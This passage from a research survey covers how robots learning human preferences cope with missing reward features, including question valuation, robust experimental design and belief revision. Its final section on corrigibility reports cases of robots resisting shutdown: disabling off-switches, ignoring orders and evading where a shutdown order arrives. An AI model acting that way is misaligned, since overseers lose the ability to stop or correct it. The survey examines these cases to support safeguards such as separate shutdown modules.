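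ALGAE has some protection against a wrong guess because it works from the person's behaviour. Suppose the heirloom bowl stands beside the laptop, and its owner guides the arm around both. GPT-4o will probably name the laptop. If the robot's next plan still differs from the owner's demonstrations, ALGAE prompts GPT-4o for another feature, listing the laptop as known, and GPT-4o may then name the bowl. The robot would still have an unnecessary laptop feature, and would need demonstrations with the two objects apart to bring that feature's weight down to zero. But if the laptop always stands beside the bowl, avoiding one also avoids the other, and ALGAE stops with the wrong feature.

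### From a name to a measurement

A robot can't use a feature until something measures it. When the options are texts, a language model can do this by reading them. In OPEN, for example, GPT-4 scores newspaper articles on ten features. MAPLE needs a model that scores whole routes on each concept, which engineers train in advance on data for each one. If a new concept is too different from the old ones, Mahmud and colleagues expect to need people to label examples.

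ALGAE asks the language model for code, and its prompts allow only features that the code can compute. For the arm, the prompt tells GPT-4o to base its answer on visible objects in the scene and gives the positions of only two objects, the laptop and the person. This keeps the model from suggesting features that can't be measured, but it also makes the tests easier because few candidates remain. On the four-legged robot, the scene description comes from cameras and a program that labels the objects. If that program labels a household shrine as a shelf, the language model has little reason to suggest keeping a wet rag away from it.

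The prompts also rule out some correct answers. GPT-4o might well be able to suggest that people clear the table quietly when a child is asleep, but the robot arm's data include no sound. A prompt that requires a feature computable from those data will therefore elicit a proxy, perhaps the height from which the robot puts down the plates.

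## What a question about an unnamed feature is worth

Users, annotators and language models can all supply a feature that a robot lacks, but asking them takes time, so the robot needs a way to decide when to ask. It could ask, "Is there anything else I should take into account?" Robots usually score a question by its expected improvement, but they can't calculate that score here, because both the probability of each answer and the reward of each behaviour come from the robot's hypotheses. The coffee robot's hypotheses cover only speed and laptop clearance. None of them gives a probability to the answer "keep the cup away from me", and none has a reward that would change if the answer were true. If a designer gave that answer the same probability under every hypothesis, hearing it would not change the robot's belief, and the value would be exactly zero.

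Researchers have proposed widening the learner's set of hypotheses, trusting those hypotheses less when choosing questions, or asking some questions regardless of their score. A designer can also set the value of an open question independently of the model.

### A term for whatever the features leave out

One way to widen the hypotheses is to add a residual term $r$ to the reward:

$$R(\xi) = w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + \dots + w_k\Phi_k(\xi) + r(\xi).$$

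The learner doesn't know $r$ but assumes it is probably small. Statisticians often model such a term as a Gaussian process, which gives similar inputs similar values. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Feng (2015) and by Forster and colleagues (2025) that adds Gaussian processes to the model when choosing experiments.

Suppose the coffee robot has learned that $w$ is 0.8, and gives each route an independent residual with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. It expects a reward of 0.8 from route A and 0.792 from route C. If it asks the person to compare the two routes, and they answer without mistakes, its expected reward from taking the route they pick is 0.965. The question is worth 0.165 more than taking route A without asking, whereas it added nothing when the robot had no residuals. The person picks C, so the robot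 takes C instead of A.

The residual also weakens what the robot learns about its weights, because it can explain any answer. The size of this effect depends on the residual's standard deviation, which someone has to choose. Suppose the robot considers $w=0.8$ and $w=0.2$ equally likely, and the person picks A over B. Without a residual, an error-free answer would make the robot certain that $w=0.8$. With a standard deviation of 0.3 it would be 92 per cent sure, and with a standard deviation of 1 only 66 per cent.

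The robot also has trouble using the person's answer in another kitchen. The answer shows that C was better than the listed features suggest, but not why. The robot has to work out which new routes resemble C, and it can compare routes only by what it records. If it doesn't record where the person sits, it may favour routes through the same part of the room, even after the person has moved there.

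### Some probability for "something else"

A designer can instead keep the existing hypotheses and add one that the listed features do not explain the person, without specifying what does. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) presents an economic theory of such a belief, in which a decision maker expects to discover consequences that she cannot yet imagine. The theory adds "none of the above" to her list of consequences and gives it a probability and a utility. The utility is low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone it excites. In the theory, both numbers can be derived from her choices among bets that someone could settle once the facts were known.

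Their example is a choice between an established drug and a new one. Each may succeed or fail, and the new one may also have an effect that nobody has foreseen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. The old drug succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The new one succeeds 70 per cent of the time, fails 20 per cent of the time and has an unforeseen effect 10 per cent of the time. If $u$ is the utility of that effect, the new drug has an expected utility of $0.7 + 0.1u$, so a patient should prefer the old one if $u$ is below −1. A patient who ignored the unforeseen effect would calculate the new drug's success rate as 70 out of 90, or 78 per cent, and always choose it.

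Under the theory, some actions can be more likely than others to reveal something new, which a robot needs when choosing questions. But the robot also has to know how a person would answer if "something else" were true. The simplest assumption is that they would pick either option with equal probability. Suppose the robot gives "something else" a probability of 10 per cent, the person has already picked A over B, and the rationality parameter is 10. Route D, which the robot can show only in a test kitchen, is slow and keeps clear of both the laptop and the person.

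| Question | Answer | Probability if the listed features suffice | Probability under "something else" | Belief in "something else" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | C | 0.48 | 0.5 | 10% |
| A or D | D | 0.005 | 0.5 | 92% |
| A or D | A | 0.995 | 0.5 | 5% |

Comparing A with C isolates the missing feature, but the answer hardly changes the learner's belief. A surprising answer is informative only when the listed features strongly predict the opposite answer. Comparing A with D gives about 0.16 bits of information about whether something is missing, but only 0.02 bits about $w$.

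Even at 92 per cent, "something else" doesn't give the robot a better route, because it assigns no rewards. It also fits a careless person about as well as a person with an unlisted reason. The robot can only use this belief to ask a more open question or hand over control.

### Random questions

A robot can ask some questions at random without a theory of what might be missing. Suppose the coffee robot chooses one question in five at random from the three possible pairs of routes. After ten questions, it has about a 50 per cent chance of having asked about A and C at least once. A real robot may have thousands of possible pairs, of which only a few isolate the missing feature.

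In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, random and carefully chosen questions did about equally well when the model was badly wrong. A learner therefore loses less by mixing in random questions when its model fits poorly, which argues for raising their share after signs of a bad fit. This result is weak evidence that random questions expose missing features, though, because the simulated learners had no way to add one.

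A better mixture would vary the questions on purpose, and *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* calls for more work on how to ask people for diverse input.

### Rules that expect the model to be wrong

Statisticians have a similar problem when they design experiments. If their model is wrong, the experiment it predicts to be most informative may teach them little. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that research on robust Bayesian analysis flourished decades ago but that much less work has addressed the choice of experiments.

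Abdulsamad and colleagues treat that choice as a game. The experimenter picks an experiment, and an imaginary opponent then picks the process that generates the data so as to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The opponent must stay within a set distance of the experimenter's model. Without that limit it could make the data unrelated to the unknowns, and every experiment would be worthless. The solution changes how the experimenter should learn as well as what to measure. In the notation for questions, the new belief is

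$$b'(w) \propto b(w)\,P(a \mid w, q)^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1,$$

where $\alpha$ expresses trust in the model. At $\alpha = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the answers stop counting and the value of every question falls to zero. Abdulsamad and colleagues say that $\alpha$ is a subjective choice, like the starting belief.

When the person picked D over A, the coffee robot became 99.75 per cent sure, wrongly, that they mainly cared about the laptop. Such caution would have helped. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the robot would have been 95 per cent sure, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ only 65 per cent. But the rule would have discounted the person's informative choice of A over B by just as much. Situational confidence is more selective, because it discounts inputs that fit badly.

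The rule also doesn't lead the robot to the missing feature. A comparison of two routes that match on every listed feature has no value at any level of trust, because raising equal probabilities to a power leaves them equal. The rule may even penalize open questions. Abdulsamad and colleagues show that when $\alpha$ is close to 1, the robust score is roughly the ordinary information gain minus a penalty for how much that gain varies across outcomes. A question that usually reveals nothing but occasionally reveals something important has a highly variable gain, so its penalty would be large.

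Their tests concerned milder errors in the model, and none left out a variable that mattered. In one, the experimenter correctly fitted a straight line, but the measurements had more extreme errors than the model assumed. In the other, an experimenter divided 100 people between two versions of a product, and the results varied more than expected. In the first test, the average error with the best designs fell from 0.257 with full trust in the model to 0.247 with the least trust. In the second, it fell from 0.106 to 0.071 at the best setting.

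*Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) has the narrower aim of guarding against small errors in the starting belief. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the usual probability model with a loss function. It reports that this method does about as well as the standard one when the model is right and tends to do better when the model is wrong. Robust rules can disagree sharply. At one setting in the product test, Abdulsamad and colleagues' rule gave all 100 people the second version, while the rule from the 2025 paper gave 39 of them the first. The two rules' average errors were 0.071 and 0.076, respectively.

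*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) comes closest to what the robot needs. One of its scores measures how well an experiment can detect that the model is wrong, much as comparing A with D did. Another measures how well an experiment holds up when the model is wrong, but Abdulsamad and colleagues point out that this score requires a class of models containing the truth. Nobody can yet write down that class for a robot with an unnamed feature. Catanach and Das demonstrate their framework on a simple mechanical system and a model of an F-16 aircraft.

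### Pricing an open question

Since none of these rules values the discovery of a new feature, a designer could estimate it directly:

$$\text{value} = P(\text{a missing feature changes the best choice}) \times P(\text{the question reveals it}) \times \text{loss avoided}.$$

In the coffee example, taking route A instead of C leaves the person worse off by 0.992. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that a missing feature changes the best choice and a 0.5 chance that an open question reveals it. The question is worth $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.992$, or about 0.05, before subtracting the penalty for asking it.

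The robot should still ask the person to compare A with B first, since that question is worth 0.3. A standard learner would stop after the answer, but the open question is then the best one left.

A misfit alarm, which sounds when no hypothesis explains the person well, can improve the timing. Suppose it sounds in 60 per cent of cases where a missing feature matters and in 10 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance after an alarm is

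$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.4.$$

| | Chance that a missing feature matters | Value of the open question |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking the alarm | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Alarm sounds | 0.40 | 0.198 |
| Alarm stays silent | 0.047 | 0.023 |

If the penalty for interrupting the person is 0.1, the robot should ask only after an alarm. It would then question 15 per cent of its users and fail to ask in 40 per cent of the cases where something important is missing. If the penalty is 0.01, it should ask everyone.

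The estimate leaves out one thing that makes the question less worthwhile and another that makes it more so. A person may name a feature that the robot can't measure, or that takes ten feature traces to teach. If the robot can use only 70 per cent of the features it hears about, the question is worth 0.035, and the effort of teaching has to be weighed against that along with the interruption. But the robot may carry coffee to the same person a hundred times, in which case one answer could be worth about 5 in total for a single interruption. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the economic theory to such long horizons.

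### Where the numbers could come from

The loss of 0.992 can be calculated only because the example's true reward is invented. Losses in real homes would probably be very uneven. If one missing feature in a hundred caused a loss of 100 and the rest caused a loss of 1 each, the average loss would be 1.99, and the rarest cases would account for about half the value of asking. A designer who estimated the loss from a few dozen households might easily see none of these cases.

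For the chance that something is missing, a company could look at how often its users have surprised it. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies beliefs about novelty of this kind. Someone who cannot list the things she has never met can still form a belief about whether the next thing will be new. After $T$ observations of $k$ different kinds, one family of rules gives

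$$P(\text{next is new}) = \frac{\alpha k + \theta}{T + \theta}.$$

(This $\alpha$ is unrelated to trust in a model.) The rule corresponds to drawing from an urn that starts with one black ball of weight $\theta$. Drawing a black ball represents a novelty, and the ball goes back with a ball of a new colour, of weight $1-\alpha$, and another black ball of weight $\alpha$. Drawing a coloured ball represents something familiar, and the ball goes back with another of the same colour. If $\alpha$ is positive, each novelty makes further novelties more likely.

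Suppose a robot maker has recorded 40 occasions on which users explained a correction, and they gave eight different reasons. With $\theta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, a rule that De Morgan proposed in 1838, the chance that the next reason is new is 1 in 41, or 2.4 per cent. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 12 per cent. If these were the chances that a missing feature matters, the open question would be worth 0.012 or 0.06. If the burden of asking is 0.01, the robot should ask in either case, but if it is 0.03, the robot should ask only with $\alpha = 0.5$. Schipper shows how to derive $\theta$ and $\alpha$ from a person's choices, so they express that person's judgement.

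The formula also assumes that each observation arises in much the same way as the last. That may be true while a company keeps selling to similar households, but not once it starts selling to nursing homes. The records are biased too, since they include only people who corrected the robot and could say why. And a new reason may leave the best route unchanged, in which case learning it adds no value in the calculation.

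The alarm's hit rate is easier to measure. Researchers can remove a known feature from the robot's list and count how often the alarm sounds, though the result applies only to missing features similar to those they removed. The hit rate also depends on which questions the robot has asked. If the listed features can explain any pattern of answers, as they can for seven independent comparisons with seven features, the alarm cannot sound. Its silence is then not evidence, so the chance that a feature is missing stays at 0.1 instead of falling to 0.047.

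Researchers could also test how likely a question is to reveal the feature. They could pick a feature that they know a participant cares about, hide it from the learner, ask the participant an open question and see whether the feature comes up. The open-ended interviews with GPT-4 didn't measure this.

### Beliefs after the feature has a name

Once the person has named a feature, the robot has to fit it into what it already believes. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that probability for the new possibilities should come from the old ones in proportion. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the rule as

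$$\frac{\pi_1(E)}{\pi_1(F)} = \frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(F)},$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the beliefs before and after the discovery, and $E$ and $F$ are any two events the person already knew about. A robot that thought $w=0.8$ twice as likely as $w=0.2$ would still think so after learning about clearance from the person.

The rule would preserve the coffee robot's mistake if applied at the wrong moment. When the person chose D over A, the robot concluded that $w=0.2$ was about 400 times as likely as $w=0.8$, because its model left out the fact that D kept the coffee away from them. Once the robot knows the real reason, it should discard that ratio, go back to the even odds it had before the first question, add the new feature, and update on the old answer using the enlarged model. If clearance from the person has a weight of 1, the choice of D has a probability of 0.98 under $w=0.8$ and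 almost 1 under $w=0.2$, so the odds stay almost even. The robot therefore needs to store people's answers as well as its latest belief. *Unforeseen Evidence* makes a related distinction between growing awareness and ordinary learning from evidence, and its more general rule allows one change of belief to combine them.

When a person names a concern the robot had left out, the robot also needs to revise the probability it reserves for "something else". Karni and Vierø allow that probability to fall, rise or stay the same. Explorers who mapped a new region had fewer left to find, whereas discovering the structure of DNA opened new questions. The concern the person named may have been the last one missing, or it may be a sign that the robot has left out many others.

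### When a confident learner stops deferring

A learner's certainty affects whether it lets people switch it off, as well as which questions it asks. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple game to show that a robot that is uncertain about what people want can have a reason to leave its off-switch alone, because a person's decision to switch it off is evidence that carrying on would be bad. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists conditions for this result. The robot's uncertainty must be well calibrated, and it must regard the person's interventions as reasonably rational. Even then, a robot that can get the same information another way may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and decide for itself.

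A learner with a missing feature may fail the first condition. After the person picks A over B, a coffee robot that assumes perfect answers is certain that $w$ is 0.8. It values route A at 0.8 and stopping at, say, 0. If the person tells it to stop because the cup is coming towards their chest, none of the robot's hypotheses makes stopping the better choice, so a robot that only maximised its expected reward would carry on.

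Carey (2017) gives an example of this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In CIRL, a robot and a person pursue the person's reward together, but only the person knows what it is. In Carey's game, a risky action gives a reward of either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. A safe action gives 1. A programmer's sign error makes one robot in ten mistake the −50 for +54, and that robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. This results in the −50 outcome 5 per cent of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected reward. The other outcomes give at most 2, so the person's expected reward is negative.

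Adding a shutdown option after the risky action doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. If programmers hard-code it to stop when told, the person can order the safe action first and then shutdown. Working robots earn 1, faulty ones earn 0, and the average is 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the place where the shutdown order reaches it, the loss returns. Rewarding the robot generously for shutting down makes the working ones shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected works only if it loses some reward by avoiding the button.

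Carey's main example is a sign error, not a missing feature, but he argues that many kinds of error would have similar effects. He writes that a robot relying on uncertainty alone would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter. A robot with a fixed list of features does not meet that condition.

One reply is that the robot could first detect the error in its model. Milli and colleagues have a robot obey its first ten orders and keep obeying if its model could not have explained them. Carey's counterexample is a robot that cannot tell two actions apart. The person always orders the better one, and the robot's model predicts every order perfectly, so the check finds no error. Once the trial period ends, the robot always performs the worse one. For a robot that doesn't measure sound, clearing the table quietly and clearing it noisily are two such actions. Always obeying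 would avoid this, but Milli and colleagues prove that if people make mistakes, a robot with a correct model of their preferences can do better than one that always obeys.

A second reply is that an order is itself evidence of what the person wants. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that a shutdown request is a credible signal of this, and that agents who care about respecting human preferences are unlikely to be indifferent to evading it. This seems right for an agent that values people's wishes for their own sake. The coffee robot's reward includes only speed and laptop clearance, so the argument doesn't apply to it unless a designer adds the person's orders to that reward.

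Others handle stopping separately from the learned reward. *The Veto Variable* treats human override as a cost that doesn't depend on the goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as an emergency stop whose utility is independent of the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks separate safety rewards above the task reward, so the robot uses the task reward only to choose among actions that the safety rewards allow. Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the program is wrong. This approach is the most convincing answer for a robot whose model is missing a feature, because it doesn't require anybody to have thought of the feature.

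Even a complete list of features would not guarantee that a robot leaves its off switch alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot may have reason to disable the switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if each of them sees only part of the situation. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL robot does respect shutdown requests, including that the person never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the robot knows what the person has observed. The second condition may fail if, for example, the person has just heard a child stir in the next room and the robot doesn't know it.

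A separate stop keeps the person safe for the moment, but the robot restarts with the same two features. The robot can still treat the stop as an alarm. If unexpected stops were as reliable as the alarm in the table, asking "Why did you stop me?" would be worth about 0.2, four times as much as an open question asked unprompted.
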